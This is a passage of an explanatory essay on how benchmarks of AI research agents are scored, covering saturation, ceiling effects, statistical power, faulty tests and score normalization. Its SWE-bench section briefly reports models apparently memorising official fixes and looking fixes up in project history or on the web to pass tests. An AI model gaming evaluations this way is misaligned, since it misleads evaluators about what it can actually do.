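One view is that engineering is part of research and a benchmark should count it, because an idea that nobody can get to work is of little use and the two abilities are hard to separate in practice. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example from a Kaggle competition on predicting magnetic interactions in molecules. Their agent added a second prediction task to its model, and the score got worse. A simple search would have dropped the idea. But the agent saw in the logs that training had taken only 15 minutes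 of the nine hours available and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer, and the idea eventually led to a gold medal. Keeping the idea was a research judgment, and the agent could make it because it had looked closely at how its own code ran.

The opposing view is that when engineering dominates a benchmark's score, the score can't show whether a model has research taste, the ability people most want to know about. *TastyBench* (2025) argues for measuring taste because a model that picks the right experiments gets more out of the same computing power. Engineering similarly affected scores on AIRS-Bench in February, when most of gpt-oss-120b's gain from tree search came from submitting valid files more often.

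Both views are reasonable, depending on what the benchmark is for. The combined score is the right measure for somebody who wants to hand a whole project to an agent, because the project fails if any part of it does. Testing whether agents could direct research requires holding the engineering constant.

For the strongest models, the second question now seems more informative. On *NatureBench*, every agent produced a gradable result on at least 93% of tasks, compared with 55% of runs on AIRS-Bench in February, though the percentages aren't strictly comparable because the benchmarks differ. In the shadow evaluations, the engineering went well but the research did not. If good agents nearly always get their code to run, requiring them to write more of it will become less useful for distinguishing between them.

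Separating engineering from judgment also matters for predicting how quickly AI research will speed up. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, point out that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If engineering takes up 60% of the time in a research project and agents do it a hundred times faster, but the other 40% takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 2.5 times faster. A benchmark that mixes engineering with judgment could still show enormous progress.

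## When is a task or a benchmark saturated?

Lupidi and colleagues write that AIRS-Bench, which withholds starter code, "prioritizes unsaturated tasks", and they conclude that the benchmark itself is "far from saturated". A task is unsaturated in this sense if it leaves room to improve on the best known solutions, whereas the benchmark is unsaturated if agents' scores still show which agent is better.

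A task is saturated when the best known solution, whoever found it, is close to the best score reachable in practice. A benchmark is saturated when the strongest systems score so close to its top that it no longer reliably separates them.

### Why one can happen without the other

WSC, one of the AIRS-Bench tasks, involves deciding whether a pronoun in a sentence refers to a highlighted phrase. The best published score is 96.2%. Bud Ecosystem's *Bud Eval Datasets*, a public collection of test data, contains 104 labelled WSC examples. A score of 96.2% is consistent with 100 correct answers out of 104, which would leave only four to correct.

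Agents could still do badly on WSC. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that a tree-search agent built on GPT-5 scored 94.2% (98 out of 104) in its best run but only 75.8% on average. The 14 agents that Lupidi and colleagues tested in February had an average normalized score of only 0.11. So WSC is close to saturated as a research problem, but it was still a useful test of those agents.

Conversely, a benchmark can be saturated while its tasks still have room for improvement, if its scoring rule gives full marks for a modest result. On FML-bench, agents nearly always beat the supplied baseline at least once, so the benchmark would be nearly saturated if that earned full marks.

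Most benchmarks contain many items, which stop being useful at different times. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a single item separates systems as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the strongest systems, and z is how far the item has leaked or developers have optimized for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability and falls away on both sides, which reflects ceiling and floor effects. Esposito and Zhang don't fit the model to benchmark scores, but it explains why a benchmark can lose its value without any change to its contents: c goes up and θ stays the same.

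A benchmark can also be saturated for some systems and not for others. *SimGuide* (2026) made five comparisons between ways of telling a planning agent about its user's preferences. The benchmark detected a difference in all five with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, in three with GPT-4o, and in only two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of these models. Many of Claude's scores were already perfect, which left little room for a better method to score higher.

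### Stagnation and human-level scores

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the ceiling. If the top systems are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, seems to have stagnated. Its top five systems scored within 1.1 points of one another, but at only about 79%. Stagnation can mean that current systems share a weakness, or that the benchmark is too noisy or faulty. Akhtar and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark in which some tests rejected correct solutions. A new kind of system can overcome a shared weakness, but no system can fairly pass a test that rejects correct answers.

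It is often hard to tell stagnation from saturation because nobody knows where the ceiling is. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a ceiling for any task in which a model generates an output:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. For an arithmetic problem, the prompt determines the answer, so R* is 1. For a short story, the right output depends partly on the reader's taste, which isn't in the prompt, so R* is below 1 and a better model can't raise it. Extra information can raise the limit on some tasks, such as a factual question that the model can look up, but Majumdar argues that the limit set by taste is permanent.

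Majumdar then used a measure of saturation from Akhtar and colleagues to compare different kinds of benchmarks. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most had top scores well below the maximum. This could be because writing has a lower ceiling, because current models are all equally mediocre writers, or because the judges are inconsistent, so the comparison can't show which benchmarks are saturated and which are stagnated.

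Systems can match human performance on a benchmark before it saturates or progress on it stagnates. In July 2019 the best system on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, scored 88.4, ahead of the human score of 87.1. That was still more than 11 points below the maximum, and later systems passed 90. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because many benchmarks have no good human score.

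### Calculating the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the best system on a leaderboard with the fifth best. The calculation has four steps.

1. Subtract the fifth system's score, s₅, from the first system's score, s₁.
2. Estimate how much this gap could vary by chance. For scores such as accuracy, the standard error of the gap is SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m], where m is the number of test items that count.
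3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get R. A small R means that the gap is small compared with the noise.
4. Calculate the saturation index, S = exp(−R²). It is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart.

The result falls into one of five categories: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

Akhtar and colleagues set m to √n by default, where n is the number of items in the test. They don't use the more obvious choice, n itself, because some of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items and would then have tiny standard errors. They therefore treat a test with 1,000 items as if it had about 32.

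Suppose that the best system scores 0.95 and the fifth scores 0.93 on 1,000 items. The gap is 0.02, and the top of the fraction in step 2 is 0.0475 + 0.0651 = 0.1126. The rest depends on m:

| Items that count (m) | Standard error | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (test size ignored) | 0.336 | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |
| 31.6 (the default, √n) | 0.060 | 0.34 | 0.89 | High |
| 1,000 (the full sample) | 0.011 | 1.88 | 0.03 | Low |

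The same two scores can thus indicate very high, high or low saturation. Switching from the default to the full sample raises the index to the power √n, so an index of 0.89 is raised to about the 32nd power.

Real benchmarks change just as much. For five of them, Akhtar and colleagues report enough detail to repeat the calculation with every item counted:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Default index | Full-sample index |
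|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

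LiveCodeBench drops from high saturation to very low. MATH-500 drops from very high to low, though its best system missed only 4 questions and its fifth best missed 9.

### How far to trust the categories

Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity. When they counted every item, only 11 of their 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category, although they say that most changes across their sensitivity tests were between neighbouring categories. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. When they compared the first system with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

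The categories also make little sense with the full sample. If five systems had exactly the same true accuracy and independent errors, luck alone would put an average of 1.6 standard errors between the highest and lowest scores. An R of 1.6 gives an index of about 0.07, so a benchmark that could not separate these systems would usually count as having low saturation. With the default and 1,000 items, the index would be about 0.92, which is far more sensible. The category boundaries seem to suit the default, so anyone who changes m should probably change them as well.

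The default has its own problem because it makes real differences look like noise. Akhtar and colleagues also give a simple test, in which two systems are statistically alike if R is at most 1.96. With 1,000 items and a best score of 0.95, the default version of this test could separate the best system from the fifth only if the fifth scored about 0.79 or lower. A gap of 950 correct answers to 790 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

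The test and the categories can also contradict each other. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of 0.02, so on nearly every benchmark in the low category, the test can't separate the first and fifth systems. It can't separate them in the worked example with the full sample, where R is 1.88, or on Humanity's Last Exam, where the default R is 1.23, even though Akhtar and colleagues say that benchmark has "strong discriminative power".

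Part of the problem is that leaderboards usually give only total scores. The formula treats two systems' errors as unrelated, even though both systems answered the same questions. In the worked example, the best system gets 50 questions wrong and the fifth gets 70 wrong. If those 70 include all of the best system's 50, the two systems differ on only 20 questions, and the best system gets all 20 right. Two equally good systems would produce a result this one-sided about once in 500,000 tries. With results for each question, researchers could often distinguish systems that seem tied on total scores.

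A more basic limitation is that the formula contains no ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far in its place, so the best system is at the ceiling by definition. Five systems that all score 0.30 would get an index of 1. They acknowledge that a high index can mean stagnation, but the name "saturation index" is still slightly misleading, because the index measures how tightly the top scores cluster.

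The index is therefore most useful for ranking benchmarks by how crowded their top scores are. The labels deserve much less weight and are not enough on their own to show that a research problem is finished.

### Sixty text benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the default index for 60 text benchmarks. They took most of their candidates from the reports that AI developers publish with new models, then added others to cover more languages and formats. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and how its makers wrote the questions.

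Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. These counts include stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench, so they don't mean that models have mastered nearly half of the benchmarks.

Larger test sets were associated with lower saturation. This is plausible, because more questions allow finer distinctions, but the association is also partly built into the formula, so some of it would appear even if the gaps between systems were unrelated to test size. For example, with scores of 0.95 and 0.93, the default index is 0.97 for a test of 100 items and 0.70 for a test of 10,000.

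Older benchmarks also tended to be more saturated, but the raw trend was not statistically significant. High saturation was found in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. Akhtar and colleagues put more weight on a regression in which age and size had the most consistent effects. The regression fits the data closely, but that isn't strong evidence because it uses many properties to explain only 60 benchmarks.

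Akhtar and colleagues found no reliable benefit from keeping test data private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated half as often as public ones, about one of the four would be saturated instead of two, and no analysis could detect such a difference with so few. They reject the hypothesis that private data help, but it would be safer to say that they couldn't test it. Private data may still be worth having, because they make it harder for a model to learn the answers in training.

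The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with a fixed choice of answers. This result is more informative because the two groups were of similar size and age. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to resist saturation better than others of similar age, but average age differed so much by type of author that the comparison is hard to interpret.

All of these findings are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned benchmarks to be old, large or private. They also depend on leaderboards that may lack the newest systems. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores for MATH-500 or for MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Developers may drop a benchmark because it is saturated, to save money, or to avoid an unflattering comparison.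 In each case, the "top five" on the leaderboard may not be the five strongest systems.

It is unclear how much of this applies to research agents. Most of the 60 benchmarks ask a model for answers, while a research agent may spend a day training models, and its score can vary widely between runs. For other kinds of scores, Akhtar and colleagues suggest estimating the noise from repeated runs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues provide the necessary figures for 30 Kaggle competitions. After 24 hours, the best system had an average percentile rank of 81.5, with a standard error of 3.2, and the fifth had 69.6, with a standard error of 2.2. This gives an R of about 3.1 and an index below 0.001, so the top scores on that benchmark were not close together. But the best system had eight processors and the fifth had one, so some of the gap reflects hardware.

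### Is AIRS-Bench unsaturated?

Some tasks are closer to saturation than others. The selection process that Lupidi and colleagues describe includes no check on how much the published best score could still improve. That is probably why the benchmark includes WSC, with a published best of 96.2%, and SVAMP, with 94.2%.

WSC may have even less room for improvement than it seems. HyperAI's *Coreference Resolution On Winograd Schema*, an online leaderboard, lists five results above 96.2%, including 100% for a version of Google's PaLM. The list apparently mixes test sets, because one entry is 98.6%, which is impossible with 104 questions (102 correct gives 98.1% and 103 gives 99.0%) but fits 144 correct out of 146. Still, if the PaLM result is for the same 104 questions, the best known solution is already perfect.

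Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a new system is better than one that missed four questions. If two equally good systems differed on four questions, one of them would answer all four correctly about one time in eight by chance.

A lower published score doesn't guarantee more room for improvement. In the ELI5 task, the agent writes long answers to open-ended questions, and the metric counts how many words they share with a reference answer. A perfect score would require using the same words as the stranger who wrote the reference answer. The best achievable score must therefore be far below perfect, but nobody knows by how much.

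The clearest proof that a task is unsaturated is an improvement on the best published result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report clear improvements on four molecule tasks, which shows that the published results there had left real room for improvement. Failure to improve is much weaker evidence of saturation, because it may only mean that nobody has tried the right method yet.

AIRS-Bench was certainly not saturated as a benchmark for agents in February, when its top three agents scored only 0.402, 0.400 and 0.391. Those three scores alone can look like stagnation, but the top five were more spread out, with the fifth agent at 0.302. The agents tested in August scored far higher.

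## How does a ceiling distort benchmark results?

A ceiling distorts results well before a benchmark is saturated. It can make steady progress look slow, hide real differences between systems, and change which system appears best.

### Steady progress looks like a slowdown

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a common scale by assuming that

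score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the ability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α determines how steeply the score rises. This is a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If α is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Equal gains in ability from there produce smaller and smaller gains in score:

| Ability above difficulty | Score | Gain in points | Share of remaining errors removed |
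|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 46% |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 56% |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 62% |

Anyone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that progress was running out. Yet each step is the same size, and each one removes a larger share of the remaining errors than the step before. (A logarithmic scale can undo some of this compression.)

Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and estimated that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units of ability a year. At that pace, each step in the table takes about 22 months. The score would rise by 23 points in the first 22 months and by 3 in the last 22, even though the models were improving at the same rate throughout. At the bottom of the curve, steady progress instead looks like years of failure followed by a sudden leap.

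A real slowdown would also flatten the scores, and a single benchmark isn't enough to tell it from a ceiling. One way to check is to give the same models harder tasks, on which they score closer to 50%. Ho and colleagues did something similar by combining easy and hard benchmarks, and found that ability had risen roughly in a straight line. Their method treats ability as a single number, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

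### Small gaps disappear into noise

Suppose that one system answers 95% of questions correctly and another answers 96%. The number of questions needed to detect the difference is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²,

where d is the gap between the scores, here 0.01, and V is the variance of the difference between the two systems' results on a question. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five.

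If the systems answer separate samples of questions, V is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0859. Each system then needs about 6,700 questions, and few benchmarks have that many.

A given difference in ability is harder to detect near the ceiling, even though scores vary less there. On the logistic curve, the difference in ability that separates 95% from 96% would separate 50% from 55.8%. Detecting it takes about 1,150 questions when scores are near 50%, and nearly six times as many near the ceiling. A one-point difference in score is harder to detect near 50%, where telling 50% from 51% takes about 39,000 questions, but it also represents a much smaller difference in ability there.

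Giving both systems the same questions usually helps a lot. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to giving two students the same exam. If they take exams from different years, one of them may score higher only because that year's questions were easier. Similar models also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and those questions don't help to decide which model is better. Only the questions on which they differ matter. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for V that takes this overlap into account. For scores of 95% and 96%, it gives the following results:

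| How the two systems' successes overlap | Questions on which they differ | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 8.6% | 6,700 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 4.3% | 3,400 |
| The better system gets everything right that the other does | 1.0% | 780 |

Real models are usually near the middle row. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Miller (2024) had already recommended paired comparisons in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

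Even pairing often isn't enough to separate closely ranked models. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, has 12,032 questions, yet Kotawala found that it was too small to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten. The number rose to six after accounting for similarities between questions on the same subject.

A statistically significant difference can also be less reliable than it seems. On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark with 10,042 questions, two models' scores differed by 0.46 points. The gap was significant under one standard statistical test (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054). Kotawala calculated that the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably.

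Benchmarks of research agents are far smaller. If two agents each attempted 20 pass-or-fail tasks once, and never passed the same task, the benchmark could reliably distinguish them only if their pass rates were as far apart as 30% and 70%. This is one reason to use finer scores and repeated runs.

How much repetition helps depends on the source of the noise. Wang distinguishes between noise from a model's varying answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% need to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing, which compares the models question by question, reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averages over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. But averaging doesn't remove the noise from the choice of questions, so running an agent a hundred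 times on 20 tasks gives a very good estimate of its performance on those tasks but a poor estimate of its performance on others.

### Good ideas stop making a difference

When researchers use a benchmark to test a method instead of a model, a ceiling can hide the method's benefit. *SimGuide* (August 2026), the study of ways to tell a planning agent about its user's preferences, gives unusually clear figures for this. One of its methods adds a worked example to each preference. For instance, the agent reads that the user takes no flights after 8 p.m. and that the user once turned down a cheaper late flight.

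The study measured the gain from these examples on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated the smallest gain that its 47 tasks could reliably detect:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a perfect score before adding examples | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| Gain from the examples | 0.094 | 0.029 | 0.002 |
| Smallest detectable gain | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.017 |

The benchmark detected all five differences between methods with Llama but only two with Claude. Most of the methods already gave Claude nearly perfect plans, so the differences between them shrank. Extra noise wasn't the cause, because noise was generally lower with Claude, and differences as large as Llama's would all have been detectable. The one comparison that involved a poor method, which told the agent nothing about the user, showed a larger difference with Claude than with Llama.

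A researcher who tested only Claude might conclude that worked examples are useless. That could be true for strong models, which may understand a rule well enough without seeing anyone apply it. Or examples might still help them on harder tasks. The study found that examples helped more on tasks with more room for improvement, but this fits both explanations, since the model may already understand the tasks with less room. Only tests on harder tasks could show which explanation is right.

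### Wrong answers and faulty tests

So far the ceiling has been 100%, but mistakes in a benchmark can lower it. If the official answers to 5 of 100 questions are wrong, a system that scores 97% must have matched at least two of those wrong answers. Above the true ceiling, in this case 95%, a higher score can mean that the system is worse or has memorised the answer key.

The true ceiling is hard to find from scores alone. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits curves to the best scores over time. The curves level off at 94% on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and at 92% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These limits are plausible, but each curve has four parameters and is apparently fitted to only seven or eight points, and the same method gives HumanEval an impossible limit of 104%.

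Checking the questions works better. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A system reads a description of a problem and must change the code so that it passes tests the system cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

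OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In about 49 of the flawed problems, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In about 26 others, the tests check for features that aren't in the description.

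If nobody could pass the 82 flawed problems, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. This is only a rough figure. Some of the 82 may be extremely difficult instead of impossible, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. (Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests must at least accept some solutions.)

The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which seemed slow. With a ceiling of 83.6%, however, the distance to the ceiling had shrunk from 8.7 points to 2.7, so models might have fixed more than two-thirds of their remaining failures on sound problems. Alternatively, they might have made no progress on sound problems, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and those are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the entire gain.

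There is good evidence that memory played some part. On one of the 31 problems, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, including one from Anthropic and one from Google. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems.

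Scores have since passed the estimated ceiling. A comment on Hacker News, apparently by a member of the team behind the benchmark, put Anthropic's best result at 93.9% in April 2026. Even a model that solved all 418 other problems would need to pass about 51 of the 82 flawed ones to get that score. Anthropic's model may have memorized the fixes, or it may have become good at guessing what a project's tests require, which is a real skill but not quite the one the benchmark was meant to measure.

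OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it had a similar problem. According to NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, which suggests a ceiling of around 70%. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in a test by the coding company Cursor, but in 63% of its successes the model had found the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell to 73.0%, much closer to the estimated ceiling. This drop of about 14 points is small given that 63% of the successes had used a fix the model found, so the model could evidently have solved most of those problems without looking anything up.

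Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted many of these changes. Tests that are too strict lower the ceiling, and tests that are too lenient raise scores. The two errors can partly cancel out in the total score, but they still make it harder to interpret.

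A research agent can create a false ceiling for itself. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent in a Kaggle competition on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Its validation code mistakenly compared text labels with numbers, so the scoring function reported an error of exactly 0 whatever the model predicted. An agent that keeps its best version would keep this one forever, since no later version could beat a perfect score. When the researchers let agents report their own validation scores, the agents' average percentile rank didn't improve between 24 and 72 hours (56.8 and then 56.3). When separate software did the scoring, it rose by about 4 points over the same period. Bugs like this one explain only part of the difference, because the agents' own validation scores were also noisier.

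### Averages hide where the progress is

If half of a benchmark's tasks are at the ceiling, a gain of 10 points on each of the others raises the average by only 5. This looks like modest progress on every task, when half the tasks improved substantially and the rest had no room to improve.

The 30 Kaggle competitions that Hambardzumyan and colleagues used are a good example. Replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 in their system raised the average percentile rank after 24 hours by about 10 points. On 13 of the tasks, the older version already ranked at 95 or above, and there the average gain was half a point. On the other 17 it was 17 points. (Dividing the tasks by the older version's scores exaggerates the contrast slightly, because some of its high scores were probably lucky.)

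The results of the newer version on individual tasks vary enormously:

| Kaggle task | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising plant diseases | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Predicting how RNA vaccines break down | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reading chemical structures from images | 16.4 | 86.1 | 93.6 |
| Predicting pressure in a ventilator | 46.2 | 58.7 | 70.1 |
| Predicting decline in lung function | 12.6 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
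| Detecting toxic comments | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Four tasks reached 100 within three hours and couldn't raise the average after that. By 24 hours, 20 of the 30 tasks were at 95 or above, and perfect scores on all 20 would have raised the overall average by only one point. Two more days of work added 11 points on the ventilator task but raised the average only from 81.5 to 83.1, so the average alone might make the extra time seem hardly worthwhile.

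The final average of 83.1 doesn't describe any task well. Twenty-three tasks scored above 92 and the other seven scored about 70 or below, so no task was within nine points of the average.

Averages can also make future progress look more predictable than it is. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their system's average scores with different numbers of processors and hours. The formula fits the Gemini 3.0 results closely, but it assumes that the average approaches 100 as computing power increases, which would require scores on the lung and toxic comment tasks to approach 100 too. With Gemini 3.1, neither score improved by as much as one point between the third hour and the last.

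Some of these ceilings come from the measure rather than the task. An agent that beats every competitor gets a percentile rank of 100, whatever its margin. The agent may have kept improving its plant disease model for days, but its rank could not rise any further. Ranks can also exaggerate differences where many competitors have nearly the same score, so an agent at the 8th percentile isn't necessarily much less accurate than one at the 50th.

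### A pass mark adds its own ceiling

Many benchmarks report how often an agent reaches some threshold. On Kaggle tasks the usual threshold is a bronze medal, and the choice of threshold can change which agent comes first. After 24 hours, a rival agent called CobraAgent compared with the Gemini 3.1 system as follows:

| Measure | CobraAgent | Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze medal or better | 78.9% | 72.2% |
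| Silver medal or better | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| Gold medal | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Average percentile rank | 72.7 | 81.5 |

CobraAgent leads on bronze and trails on everything else. The bronze rate gives a run that barely earns a medal the same credit as one that wins the competition, and 57% of the other system's medals were gold, compared with 21% of CobraAgent's. The lead on bronze is also small enough to be chance: it amounts to about 6 runs out of 90. The gap in gold medals, about 22 runs, is very unlikely to be. (The other system also had eight processors to CobraAgent's one.)

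A made-up example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose ten tasks each have a pass mark at the 90th percentile. One agent reaches the 91st percentile on eight tasks and fails completely on two. Another comes first on seven and reaches the 40th percentile on three. The first agent has a higher pass rate than the second, 80% against 70%, but a lower average percentile, 72.8 against 82.

A pass mark creates a ceiling even when the task leaves agents plenty of room to improve. If a task has a pass mark of 80 points out of 100, and an agent's score typically varies by about 3 points between runs, an agent averaging 80 passes half the time. One averaging 83 passes 84% of the time, one averaging 86 passes 98% of the time, and one averaging 89 almost always passes. That last agent could gain another 11 points without any visible change in its pass rate.

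A pass mark also hides differences between scores below it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that an agent can improve from the 5th to the 55th percentile without winning any more medals. They prefer percentile rank for this reason, and because a tiny change in score near a medal boundary can change the result.

### When a small gain is important

Some small gains near the ceiling are important. A system that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its errors, which matters a great deal if each error costs money or somebody has to check for it.

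It matters even more when a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and s is the chance of success that somebody requires, the longest task is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For an even chance of success, a model that gets 99% of steps right can manage a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% it can manage 138. Half a percentage point therefore doubles the length of the task, adding 69 steps, whereas an improvement from 80% to 90% adds only three or four.

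This inverts the earlier pⁿ formula and makes the same unrealistic assumptions, but an experiment by Sinha and colleagues supports the general point. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, so a one-step test would have been saturated. Over longer runs, larger models kept the total correct for many more steps than smaller ones. Within 15 steps, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had lost the correct total in more than half of its runs. These were small models from 2025 that had to answer without reasoning first, and models that could reason did far better.

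Unfortunately, gains like these are expensive to prove. With separate samples, showing that a system has halved its error rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 questions. Going from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700, and from 0.1% to 0.05% about 47,000. (The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is of no help here, since by default it treats a test as much smaller than it is.)

A score near the ceiling can also mislead when some of the remaining errors come from faulty questions rather than from the system. If 1% of the questions are impossible to answer correctly, a system that improves from 98% to 98.9% has cut its error rate on the sound questions tenfold, from about 1% to about 0.1%, although its score rose by only 0.9 points. If its score then rises to 99.5%, at least part of the extra 0.6 points must come from the impossible questions.

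## How do the reference points and scale of a score change the result?

A benchmark with 20 tasks has to combine accuracies, forecasting errors and other measures into one number. The usual method is to normalize each raw result x between a lower reference point L and an upper one U:

normalized score = (x − L) / (U − L).

A result equal to L becomes 0 and a result equal to U becomes 1. If L is 50% accuracy and U is 90%, an agent with 80% accuracy scores 0.75. If L is 70% instead, an agent with the same accuracy scores 0.5.

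### Scores measured from starter code

The starter code's result is an obvious choice for the lower reference point. METR used it in RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering tasks published in November 2024. Each task came with a starting solution that ran but left a lot of room for improvement, so participants could spend their time improving a program instead of getting one to run. The starting solution scored 0, and a strong reference solution, which METR wrote and hid from participants, scored 1. A score above 0 meant that a participant had improved on the starting solution.

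METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. About 82% of the attempts beat the starting solution, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. The agents used 2024 models, so the comparison is out of date, but the scoring method is still worth understanding.

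Ratios such as "four times as high" depend on where the zero is. Suppose the starting solution gets 20 points, the reference 80, an expert 26 and an agent 44. If the starting solution counts as 0 and the reference as 1, the expert scores 0.1 and the agent 0.4, four times as high. If zero points counts as 0 instead, they score 0.33 and 0.55, and the agent's score is only 1.7 times the expert's. The agent is ahead either way, but the ratio depends partly on how many points the starter code gets.

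Speed-ups show the same problem more clearly. Suppose an agent has to make a training script faster, and its final program takes 10 minutes while the reference solution takes 8.

| | Starter code takes 60 minutes | Starter code takes 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over the starter code | 6.0 times | 1.2 times |
| Normalized score, from minutes | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Normalized score, from the logarithm of minutes | 0.89 | 0.45 |

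The agent's program is equally fast in both columns, but its achievement looks much larger when the starter code is slow. An agent that cut the 60-minute script to 20 minutes could report a threefold speed-up, although its program would be half as fast as the one with a speed-up of 1.2. Using logarithms, as RE-Bench did for running times, makes every halving of the time count equally, but the score still depends on the starting point.

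Percentage improvements also depend on the starter code's score. The starter code for Kampa and colleagues' image classification task has an accuracy of 0.343, so a perfect classifier would count as a 192% improvement. If the starter code had an accuracy of 0.686, the same classifier would count as a 46% improvement.

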